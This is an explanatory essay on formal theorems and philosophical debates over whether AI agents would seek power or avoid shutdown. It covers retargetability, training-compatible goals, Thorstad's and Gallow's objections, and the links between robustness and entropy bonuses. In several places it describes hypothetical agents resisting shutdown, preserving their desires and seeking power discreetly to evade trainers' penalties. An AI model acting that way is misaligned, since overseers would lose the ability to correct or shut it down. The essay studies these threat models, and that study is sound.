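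In general, a decision rule is n-fold retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that produces A has n rearrangements that produce B, and none of these rearrangements coincide. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many settings in each orbit then favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues had asked whether more ways to make the exchange would guarantee a stronger tendency, and this theorem shows that they do. In the building, the closet can exchange rewards with the hall or any of the three rooms, so n is 4 and the ratio is 96 votes to 24.

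The table applies several decision rules to the building, for a patient agent and rewards that are all different.

| How the agent decides | How often it goes right |
|---|---|
| Goes to the place with the highest reward | 4/5 of reward arrangements |
| Goes to the place with the lowest reward | 4/5 of reward arrangements |
| Picks one of the five places at random and goes there | 4/5 of the time |
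| Tosses a coin at the junction | 1/2 of the time |
| Always goes to the closet | never |

Four of the five places are on the right, so any rule that treats the places alike will usually lead there. An agent that seeks the worst place is as likely to go right as one that seeks the best. The result is therefore general, but it also holds for agents that "seek" a place only in a very weak sense.

The coin-tosser goes right less often because it chooses between doors rather than destinations. Turner and Tadepalli give a clearer example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the reward depends on the move itself, most reward functions favour one of the four fatal moves. If the reward depends on where the player ends up, most favour climbing down.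 So the theorems predict survival only for agents whose decisions depend on outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions alone less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

They use the same game to argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. DQN, an early deep learning method, explored too poorly to get out of the first room, so no reward for treasure elsewhere could change what it did. An agent trained with a method that could explore the next three rooms could be redirected. If it stayed in the first room because the key there was worth more than a sword farther on, swapping the two rewards would make it leave to fetch the sword.

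Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world. The argument from the game is only partly formal, and the step to the real world is a guess about future training. The guess fits the way companies sell AI systems, since a system that users can direct to many tasks is retargetable almost by definition. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results would not be alarming if an AI's decisions were not retargetable, or if its aims matched those of people. They would want a robotic cartographer, for instance, to prevent its own deactivation.

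### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out goals that would have led to different behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the voting argument still works for the goals that remain. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

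In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit that training perfectly. When experimenters later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar prove a theorem about a trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and no action leads back to any state it saw in training. Rewards in these unfamiliar states had no effect on the agent's behaviour in training, so any rearrangement of them gives another goal compatible with that behaviour. If shutdown is best under one such goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly gives a goal under which shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. When there are n such repeatable states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals lead the agent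 to avoid shutdown.

If the building is the new situation and the closet is shutdown, the hall and the three rooms are the states the agent could keep visiting, so the share of goals that favour avoiding the closet is at least 4/5. It can be far higher because Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the reward for shutdown only once, while in Turner and colleagues' model the agent keeps collecting it forever. If the agent collects it only once, with evenly drawn rewards and γ at 0.9, fewer than one goal in 30,000 would favour the closet. How a theorist models shutdown can therefore matter more than how many options the agent keeps by avoiding it.

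The theorem also requires rewards that are never negative. If every step brought a negative reward, shutdown would end the losses, and the agent might prefer it. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with a high discount factor, a finite environment and a complete separation between the new situation and the training.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. The random choice is probably the least realistic assumption, since a learning method may strongly prefer some compatible goals to others. If the method tended to extend an agent's cooperative behaviour to new situations, it would not matter that most compatible goals favoured avoiding shutdown. They leave the question of how likely their assumptions are to future work.

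### Who does the averaging

Each optimal agent in these theorems has one reward function and goes wherever is best under that function, which doesn't need to reward having options. The theorist does the averaging, by working out what many different agents would do and counting the results. An agent whose goal is room 2 doesn't need to know how many other goals the hall would serve, and it never calculates its POWER.

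The lobby and corridor example shows that the agents do not choose their actions by averaging over goals. If they did, they would all go north to the lobby, where POWER is higher, but two thirds of them go northeast. An agent whose designer made POWER its reward would stand in the hall forever, as an empowerment maximiser does. An agent unsure of its own goal would also have to do some averaging, but the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems know their reward functions.

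This removes one reason to believe in a drive to keep options open, though it can't show that real systems lack one. Suppose an observer is watching either an agent that always keeps its options open or a patient agent whose rewards came from the even draw. The first always turns right at the junction and the second does so four times in five, so a right turn raises the odds of a drive by a factor of only 1.25. If the agent is still in the hall much later, the factor rises to 5, because only one ordinary goal in five would keep it there. If the observer also knows that one of the rooms would serve the agent's goal better than the hall, an ordinary goal can't explain why a competent agent is still waiting.

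## The case that having a goal is not enough

A patient agent turns right at the junction for four reward functions in five, and nobody is harmed. Thorstad asks what else an argument needs before it reaches a machine that takes control from people. He splits the usual thesis into three claims, which for power come to this:

- Goal Realization: having power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
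- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization can hold without Goal Pursuit. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to this point, give the example of a state that seeks power without destroying its competitors, because it values the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly.

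The theorems about shutdown suggest that an agent with a harmful aim would resist being shut down, but they don't explain why it would have a harmful aim. An agent that wants to save whales also does better if it stays on.

A defender of the any-goal view can answer that Thorstad refuses to rob banks only because he already has other values, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a machine will have them. Thorstad replies that the size of the error matters, since an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires an agent that values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the loss of human control. He doubts that training will go so badly wrong in systems that understand moral reasons as well as language models do. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly,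 it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it has tools and a task to finish. But he is right that the defender needs to show that the error would be large enough, which can't be done by counting goals.

### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with "Dreamland", a large network of states. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network.

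Suppose the closet in the building becomes a wing of 16 connected rooms, each with a different flock to count. There are now 16 places on the left and still four on the right. If all the rewards differ, then in 16 of every 20 arrangements a patient agent does best by going left. Most arrangements now favor left instead of right, although an agent that goes left is as harmless as before.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to fix by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that 16 rooms of sheep are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for the second answer, but it means giving up the original method, because if 16 states can count as one, the number of states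 on each side no longer shows how likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

The best reply is to count the features that goals depend on instead of counting states. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where all screens with the same inventory earn the same reward. If the 16 rooms likewise share one reward, the building again has five separate rewards, and four in five arrangements of them favour going right. This restores the result, but someone must first decide which features the agent's goals depend on. An agent that cared which flock it was counting would still have 16 options in the wing.

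### Goals an agent might have had

Thorstad also objects that the theorems count rearrangements of an agent's values, which he calls "motivationally inert" because the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and he thinks this is the most natural way to understand the worry.

His counterexample is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he was close to becoming one. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, the four values can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and 18 of them rank a crime highest. Listing more crimes would raise that share without making him more dangerous.

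One reply, based on retargetability, is that the rearrangements can describe settings a developer could choose, not only what a particular agent might have become. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. A developer can swap two numbers in a reward function, and a good enough training method will then produce a different agent, whereas Thorstad's parents had no such way to make him a robber. We can therefore learn something from the rearrangements about the range of agents a method can produce, but not which of them developers will make.

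Krakovna and Kramar have a better reply, because their argument about training-compatible goals concerns the values that developers did not choose. If training covered helping and robbing but never blackmail, the agent could assign any value to blackmail, however carefully the developers chose its values for the other two.

Thorstad would expect an agent that had learned not to rob people to see that blackmail is wrong too. He argues that as systems become more capable and train on a broader range of situations, they generalise wrongly in fewer ways. How far learned values carry over to new situations is an empirical question, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that they don't carry over.

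### What random desires favour

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) starts by granting that the desires of a superintelligent agent, Sia, might as well be random, and asks what rationality alone would lead Sia to do. Sia's desires assign a number to every "world", meaning a complete way that history might go. Gallow assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that numbers above and below it are equally likely, and that the numbers for different worlds are independent. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each world is.

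For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings it enormous resources. When there are more options, or further choices to come, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling, and a middling option is seldom the best. Gallow proves this for numbers drawn from a bell curve, and in his example with three options, Sia's chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%. In a more extreme case, Sia can enter either of two rooms or let an eight-sided die send it to one of eight alcoves for good. It chooses the die about 27% of the time and each room about 37%. More sides would make little difference, because Gallow also proves that with three options, the chance of choosing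 any one of them can't fall below 25%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Improving its own mind may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what a smarter version of itself would choose.

Sia also tends to keep its current desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and can first adopt new desires that would make it take prize A. Changing its desires leads to one particular world, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two others. If the values Sia assigns to these three worlds are random draws from the same distribution, the best world is one of those two others two times in three, so Sia keeps its desires that often.

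The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten different prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so Sia waits on the first day nine times in ten. The same arithmetic explains why agents go to the hall in four cases out of five, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that the bias exists, but they disagree about how much it shows.

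According to Gallow, a bias toward choices that lead to more choices does not show that Sia, his hypothetical agent, will try to stay alive. He imagines a game of Russian roulette in which Sia can stop safely at any point or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game can last ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, and ten of them begin by pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would nearly always play, because playing leads to more choices.

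The bias also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people. People might threaten Sia's existence, so removing them could protect its later choices. But other agents also force Sia to make decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer. A plan to eliminate people could also leave a lot to chance, because its outcome would depend on how they responded. Gallow adds that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

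### Plans, first moves and similar worlds

A commenter on Gallow's draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, posted online in 2023, argued that he was comparing the wrong things. Any two complete plans may be equally likely to be the better one, yet nearly all the best plans may begin with the same move. In the building, for example, a patient agent with random rewards is as likely to prefer the closet to room 2 as the reverse, but it turns right four times in five.

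The commenter described an agent that could either make a long series of small changes to the world or spend its first move improving its technology and then make larger ones. Gallow answered that two opposing biases applied. More plans begin with a move that opens up further choices, but such plans also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter replied that even if everything were predictable and the number of available actions stayed the same, so that neither bias applied, larger changes would still be an advantage.

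Whether agents would seek power depends on Gallow's assumption that the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another. Suppose an agent on a long road has ten moves, and in each it can go one metre left, go one metre right or stay put. It can finish in 21 places. If it spends the first move fetching a bicycle and then travels in steps of ten metres, it can finish in 19 places spread over a much longer stretch. If the value of each place is drawn at random and independently, the bicycle leaves the agent slightly worse off, because it has two fewer places to choose from. But if neighbouring places have similar values, the 21 nearby places are all about equally good, and the bicycle might take the agent somewhere much better.

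Another commenter objected that the assumption is unrealistic because an agent should value similar worlds similarly. Dropping it helps the any-goal view. The bicycle becomes useful, and the rooms of Dreamland count as roughly one option. In the roulette example, if Sia values all the ways of surviving equally and all the ways of dying equally, it plays only if it would rather be dead, which is true half the time. But dropping the assumption also weakens Krakovna and Kramar's argument, because values learned in training would then carry over to similar situations outside it.

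The second commenter added that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is by how often real training produces them. Gallow's paper ends similarly, with a call for empirical work on which goals AI systems are likely to have.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to answer Gallow without assigning probabilities to goals. It treats people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence. It concedes that it can't predict what the agent will do without knowing the size of the incentive, so it doesn't establish Goal Pursuit.

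Tarsney's simpler answer to the point about size is that even odds of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is fair, but Gallow's results don't establish even odds of anything as specific as seizing power from people.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney wants a definition of power that works for any decision and any final goal. In his framework, a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, and an agent chooses a lottery by choosing a strategy. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

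His "random agent" meets three conditions. Any assignment of values to the outcomes is as likely as the same values assigned in a different order, no assignment is ruled out, and the agent values some outcomes more than others. He then proves how such an agent would choose between two situations, A and B, under four meanings of "wider".

| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
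|---|---|
| A offers every lottery in B, and more | More likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends such a copy in every direction | More likely to choose A |

Tarsney thinks the convergence claim is true in this sense. By doing nothing, a living agent could usually get the one lottery a dead agent has. It also has others, so survival gives it more power under the first meaning. All-purpose resources such as money or energy might extend its range in every direction, and an agent would then accept some loss or risk to get them.

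Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they do not fit the first two rows. Even the choice at the junction fits only the third row, because an agent that goes to the hall can no longer reach the closet.

Some choices fit none of the rows, as in this example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs. An agent can try to get one of five prizes by choosing between two doors. Behind the *veto* door, it rules out one prize and receives one of the other four at random. Behind the *boost* door, it names a favourite, which it gets with probability 3/7, and it gets each of the others with probability 1/7. An agent that is easy to please values four of the prizes at 1 and the fifth at 0. Its expected value is 1 from the veto door and 0.86 from the boost door, so it chooses the veto. An agent that is hard to please values one prize at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected value is 0.25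 from the veto door and 0.43 from the boost door, so it chooses the boost.

An observer who knows only that the agent's goals are random can't say which door it is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with random goals will favour. By contrast, an empowerment maximiser that can see which prize it receives always chooses the veto door, because that door gives it 0.32 bits of influence and the boost door gives it only 0.19.

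Tarsney's own reply is that the ranking problem matters least in the cases people worry about most, where an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so the range of lotteries it offers includes every other range, and the easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents would both want it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The problem matters more in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky.

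He also allows that an agent could dislike power-seeking itself. An observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it is more likely to dislike power than to like it. But developers know something about their agents and can try to train them to dislike power-seeking.

### Other places the motive could come from

Thorstad presents his paper as extending Gallow's conclusion that showing agents will seek power in a problematic way requires substantive assumptions about what those agents are like and what they want. If this is right, a prediction of serious power-seeking has to rest on something in the agent's objective or training. An option-keeping term is one possible basis, and it would be enough for some kinds of power-seeking.

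A goal that can always use more resources, combined with little concern for people, would also be enough to produce power-seeking. A goal that is hard to satisfy might be enough too, if the agent has a real chance of gaining near-absolute power. Training could also lead an agent to value power, even if nobody wrote that into its reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often leads to useful outcomes that trainers reward. Trainers who penalise power-seeking whenever they notice it may end up rewarding agents that do it discreetly.

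These agents would choose differently between Dreamland and the rest of the building. An empowerment maximiser that could tell the 16 rooms apart would have 4 bits of empowerment there and only 2 in the hall, so it would go in and stay, whether or not the rooms contained anything useful. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would stay out, because Dreamland has no paperclips. An agent that had learned to value power in training might go either way, depending on whether the wing resembled the situations in which power had been useful.

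## Whether robust steering by itself requires spare options

Reliability might also give an agent a reason to gather resources. The agent that wants the closet steers robustly in Flint's sense without collecting anything, but so far people have only dragged it back to the junction. If they also jammed the door, it would need a crowbar or another way in, and if they kept inventing new obstacles, it might never have enough tools.

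### How many responses a regulator needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treats regulation as a game between two players. The game uses a table with a row for each possible disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in every cell. The first player picks a row. The second player, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The regulator wins if the outcome in the chosen cell is acceptable.

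Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gave the same response would get a different outcome for each disturbance. To keep the outcome constant, it must use a different column for each row, and once it has used all its columns, the next row brings a new outcome. With r disturbances and c responses, there must therefore be at least r/c different outcomes.

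Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A disturbance turns it forward from 0 by 0 to 7 clicks, and a regulator must bring it back to 0 or 1. With eight disturbances and two tolerable outcomes, the regulator needs at least 8/2 = 4 responses, or 2 bits. Four are enough, because it can turn the dial back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 clicks. Without the 6-click response, it could not correct a disturbance of 6 or 7. With four more responses, it could return the dial to 0 every time, but that is no better if 1 is just as good.

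The variety of outcomes, measured in bits, is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. For the dial, this minimum is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The law gives only a minimum, and a regulator with plenty of responses can still fail with some tables. So robustness requires options when Ashby's assumptions hold, but only up to a limit set by the disturbances and by how much variation the target allows.

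A regulator with enough responses to force one outcome may not be able to force others. In Ashby's first table, the regulator can force any of three outcomes, so whoever chooses its target has complete control over the outcome. In another table, with five disturbances and four responses, the regulator can always force outcome *a* but can never force outcome *c*.

The assumption about columns excludes passive protection. A tortoise's shell reduces many different blows to the same negligible disturbance, so the tortoise doesn't need a separate response to each. Ashby contrasts it with a fencer who wears no armour and has to see each attack coming and parry it. He allows for passive protection by letting each outcome appear k times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to r/(ck). With eight disturbances, two tolerable outcomes and k equal to 4, a single response can be enough.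 The ball in Flint's bowl has no choice of response, because the sides of the bowl return it to the bottom.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, draws a much stronger conclusion from the law. It argues that a system should always try to maximise its internal variety because it could face unlimited kinds of disturbance. This would come close to deriving the drive view from robustness alone. But the law sets only a minimum for variety, and the argument ignores the downsides of extra variety and how likely each disturbance is.

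Heylighen and Joslyn also give a counterexample to the cruder versions of the law. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it copes with a complex environment. Sequences of these two actions give it somewhat more variety, since ten successive choices allow 1,024 sequences, but it copes without acquiring any new kind of action.

The argument for unlimited variety is more persuasive when the disturbances come from an opponent. Under Ashby's law, the amount of information a regulator can receive also limits how well it can regulate. One of his exercises describes a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together send him only 576,000 bits a day. He would need at least 174 signallers for complete regulation, and 17 more if the enemy added a division.

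### How much reserve is worth its cost

Ashby's law covers what a regulator needs if it must never fail. Most agents can accept some risk, and the following invented figures illustrate how much reserve such an agent would want. A unit of reserve might be a spare key or a day's fuel. With no reserve, the agent has a 0.1 chance of losing its target each year. Each unit halves that risk and costs 0.01 of what the target is worth. Over T years, an agent with r units of reserve has an expected loss of about

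T × 0.1 × 2^(−r) + 0.01r

The loss is smallest when 2^r = 10T ln 2, which makes r about 9.4 units for a 100-year task and 16.1 for a 10,000-year task. Making the task a hundred times longer adds fewer than seven units, because each doubling of T adds one. In both cases the agent stops adding units when its total remaining risk is about 1.4%.

Different assumptions can change this result completely. If holding reserve has no drawback, the agent has no reason to refuse more, although the benefit of each extra unit soon becomes tiny. Over 100 years, the 21st unit reduces the total risk by about five in a million, so even a very small drawback would stop the agent from adding it.

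Risk may also fall more slowly, for instance because one fire can destroy all the spare keys. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1/(1 + r), so that nine units are needed to cut it to a tenth. Adding up yearly risks this large is too inaccurate, so the table uses the actual chance of surviving all T years.

| How reserve affects risk | Cost per unit | Best reserve for 100 years | Best reserve for 10,000 years |
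|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit halves it | 0.01 | 9.4 | 16.1 |
| It falls as 1/(1 + r) | 0.01 | 25 | 0 |
| Each unit halves it | 0.0001 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
| It falls as 1/(1 + r) | 0.0001 | about 310 | about 2,600 |

The zero means the agent gives up, because enough protection for 10,000 years would cost more than the target is worth. If each unit of reserve costs a hundredth as much, the same agent wants about 2,600 units, over a hundred times as many as it would want if each unit halved the risk. An agent with a modest target can therefore want very different amounts of resources, depending on how well they protect the target and what they cost.

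No fixed reserve is enough if the target must hold forever, because any constant yearly risk eventually makes failure nearly certain. The reserve has to keep growing, but it can grow slowly. If each unit halves the risk and the agent holds 2 log₂ t units in year t, it has about an 84% chance of never failing. That is about 20 units after a thousand years and 40 after a million. An agent that discounts the future needs a much smaller reserve, because with a discount factor of 0.99 a year, all future years together count for only as much as about 100 undiscounted years.

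### What an entropy bonus adds

Some common training methods include a term that favours options directly. In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, the agent maximises the expected total of

R(s, a) + αH(π(·|s))

H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and α, the temperature, sets how much that entropy counts. If n actions are equally good, the agent does best to use them equally often, and the bonus adds α ln n to the value of the state. This is an option-keeping term, although it counts actions whether or not they lead to different outcomes. In the earlier choice of workshops, 16 useless buttons would add 2.77α points per step, so a robot trained this way would accept the drop from 10 points to 9 whenever α was above 0.36.

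A preference for options can make an agent more robust. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, tested this preference in a grid world where the agent had to get past a cliff. A fence blocked the fatal move, so squares beside the cliff offered three actions instead of four and an entropy bonus of at most α ln 3, where α is the temperature. At higher temperatures, the agent took a longer route, farther from the edge. An agent that maximised entropy alone and started on the left tended to go to the top left corner instead of the target.

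The same researchers trained a pendulum to lean towards 40 degrees, which its motor was too weak to hold, and penalised it for tilting beyond 90. At higher temperatures it stayed closer to upright and withstood more random interference with its actions, although it had met none in training. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly. At high temperatures, training sometimes produced a robot that was very hard to dislodge but made no progress, like the empowerment maximiser in the hall. It stood still and collected the reward for not falling over.

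### A theorem linking entropy to robustness

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this kind of training optimises a lower bound on how well the agent would do under the worst of a range of disturbances. For a task with N steps, positive rewards and α equal to 1, the bound is

lowest J over the disturbed environments, with reward R ≥ N × exp(J in the training environment, with reward R̄)

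J is the expected total of reward and entropy. To do well on R in disturbed environments, the agent must train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

R̄ = (1/N) ln R + H(s′|s, a)

The disturbances change the probabilities p(s′|s, a) that each action leads to each next state. An imagined adversary picks the new probabilities p̃ after seeing the agent's policy, subject to a budget ε:

average of Σ ln ∫∫ [p(s′|s, a)/p̃(s′|s, a)] da ds′ ≤ ε

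The sum is over the states the agent visits, and the average is over its possible trajectories in training. The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. Making a common transition rare uses a lot of the budget. A door that always opened in training and now never opens would exceed any budget, so the theorem doesn't cover the closet-seeker's jammed door.

Eysenbach and Levine also show that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger disturbances. But as a side effect, the second term of the pessimistic reward rewards the agent for going where outcomes are noisy. Each turn in the dice room would add ln 8, or 2.08 nats. They explain that an adversary should find such places harder to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, the term is constant and has no effect.

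The result is exact when the disturbance changes the reward instead. For example, with α equal to 1, an agent choosing between two levers with rewards of 2 and 1 picks the better lever 73% of the time. The worst reward function in the permitted set is R − ln π, which gives both levers a reward of 2.31, so the adversary gains nothing from the agent's preference for one of them.

The experiments are consistent with this. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robot arms to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. An arm trained with the entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while an arm with ordinary training almost always hit it. In another test, they trained arms to insert a peg in a hole, then searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both arms nearly always succeeded after small shifts, but only the arm trained with the bonus still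 succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres. Neither could handle larger shifts. When they knocked the puck aside during a task, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with the bigger disturbances.

The robustness therefore depends on a fairly large bonus, which can also do harm. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on two chaotic systems with noisy observations. In one, larger bonuses kept improving robustness, but in the other they began to reduce it beyond a certain point.

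Some targets require an agent to stay in states where very few actions will do, and an entropy bonus can lead it away from them. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give a simple example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. An agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. With α equal to 1, the bad state is worth about −0.3 and the good one about −0.6, because the agent can act freely in the bad state without making things worse. The agent therefore chooses the bad state, although precise control in the good one would bring more reward. They found a similar problem with a simulated quadcopter. Under realistic physics, a standard maximum-entropy method always failed to follow a path, while a method without that objective could learn to do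 it.

### Whether robustness implies entropy

Eysenbach and Levine derive robustness from entropy maximization. An argument that robust agents must value options would need the converse, that robustness requires entropy maximization, which does not hold in general.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that a KL penalty for departing from a default policy also protects against changes in reward. When the default policy chooses evenly among the available actions, this is the same penalty that removed the occupancy agent's preference for options. Training can therefore make an agent robust to changes in reward without making it prefer states with more options. The paper also describes the link that Eysenbach and Levine found for changed dynamics as weak and limited to particular kinds of disturbance.

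Robustness doesn't always require random choices either. Suppose an agent has to commit to one of two doors, and an opponent who knows its policy can jam doors with wedges. If the opponent has a wedge for each door, tossing a coin doesn't help. If the opponent has only one wedge and must place it before the coin lands, tossing a coin gets the agent through half the time, while a fixed choice always fails. With three doors and one wedge, choosing at random works two times in three.

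The same distinction appears in the general theory. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that some deterministic policy is always optimal when the worst case for each action is independent of the others. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising can improve the worst case when the possible disturbances to different actions in a state are linked, as they are when the opponent has only one wedge.

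An agent that can see which door is wedged has no need to randomise. It needs two doors and a rule for choosing the free one, and a third door adds nothing. As in Ashby's game, needing options is different from randomising among them, because the agent's policy has no entropy but its success still depends on having a second door.

Training can also penalise changes in behaviour without giving the final agent a preference for varied behaviour. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, train an agent on recorded data, using several models of how the world might work. They assume the worst of these models and penalise the agent for departing from its policy in the previous round. Suppose two actions have worst-case values of 2 and 1, and the weight on the penalty is 1. If those values stay fixed, each round multiplies the odds of the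 better action by about 2.7, so an agent that starts at even odds chooses it more than 99% of the time after five rounds. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent settles on the actions with the best worst-case value.

Their agent also learns to avoid unfamiliar actions, because the models' predictions differ most for those. This kind of robustness makes an agent stick to familiar actions, so it might leave a new source of resources alone.

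### When a robust agent keeps expanding

An agent that only wants to protect its target has a reason to gather more resources as long as each addition lowers the overall risk of failure. It could keep gathering them for a long time if the target must hold indefinitely and inventive opponents keep finding new ways to threaten it. It would also prefer money or computing power to a spare closet key, because general resources help against threats it hasn't foreseen. The agent could build up a good deal of power even if its objective has no option-keeping term.

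But resources can create new risks. A larger stockpile has more parts that can fail, and it may attract thieves or alarm the neighbours. In the reserve example, suppose each unit halves the original yearly risk but adds a new yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. The total risk is then lowest at 12.8 units. Adding more reserve would make the target less safe, however long the agent had to protect it and even if reserve were free.

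Expansion also stops early when the target state is hard to undo. Once the closet-seeker is permanently locked inside, it may need no further resources, because the lock also stops other people from dragging it out. By contrast, an agent that has to keep a room at 20 degrees will need fuel every winter.

Lowering the risk would help to distinguish a robust agent from one that values options for their own sake. If the yearly risk in the original example fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the best reserve for 100 years would drop from 9.4 units to 2.8. An agent only protecting its target would stop replacing units as they wore out. An empowerment maximiser would still want to replace them if they gave it more distinguishable things to do.

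## Whether uncertainty about goals hides an option-keeping objective

An agent may also keep its options open because it doesn't yet know what it will want or be asked to do. The prize-hunter in the building, for example, ranked the doors by how many places lay behind them until it learned where the prize was. If most AI systems were similarly uncertain about their goals, an ordinary objective would often contain an option-keeping one, and the drive view and the any-goal view would be hard to tell apart.

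### Choosing a menu before choosing a dish

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one dish from it later. Someone who already knows what they will want should value a menu by its best dish, so combining two menus gives them nothing better than the better of the two. Kreps allowed for people who strictly prefer the combined menu to either part. He assumed that a person can rank all the menus consistently, and added two axioms:

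- A menu is at least as good as any menu that offers only some of its dishes.
- If adding certain dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that includes the first one doesn't improve that either.

The second axiom excludes, for example, a person who has no use for a sandwich when stew and salad are available but wants one as soon as soup is available too. Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when some list of possible future tastes reproduces it through the formula

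V(menu) = Σ over tastes of [the value, under that taste, of the best dish on the menu]

Suppose a person will turn out to be either hungry or not hungry.

| Dish | Value if hungry | Value if not hungry | Value as the only dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Salad | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A person who had to commit now would choose the sandwich. But adding the sandwich to a menu with both stew and salad leaves the menu's value at 6 + 4 = 10. The person values a dish only for the evenings on which they would order it, and the sandwich is never the best choice when the other two are available. Empowerment, by contrast, always increases by 0.58 bits when the number of distinguishable outcomes goes from two to three.

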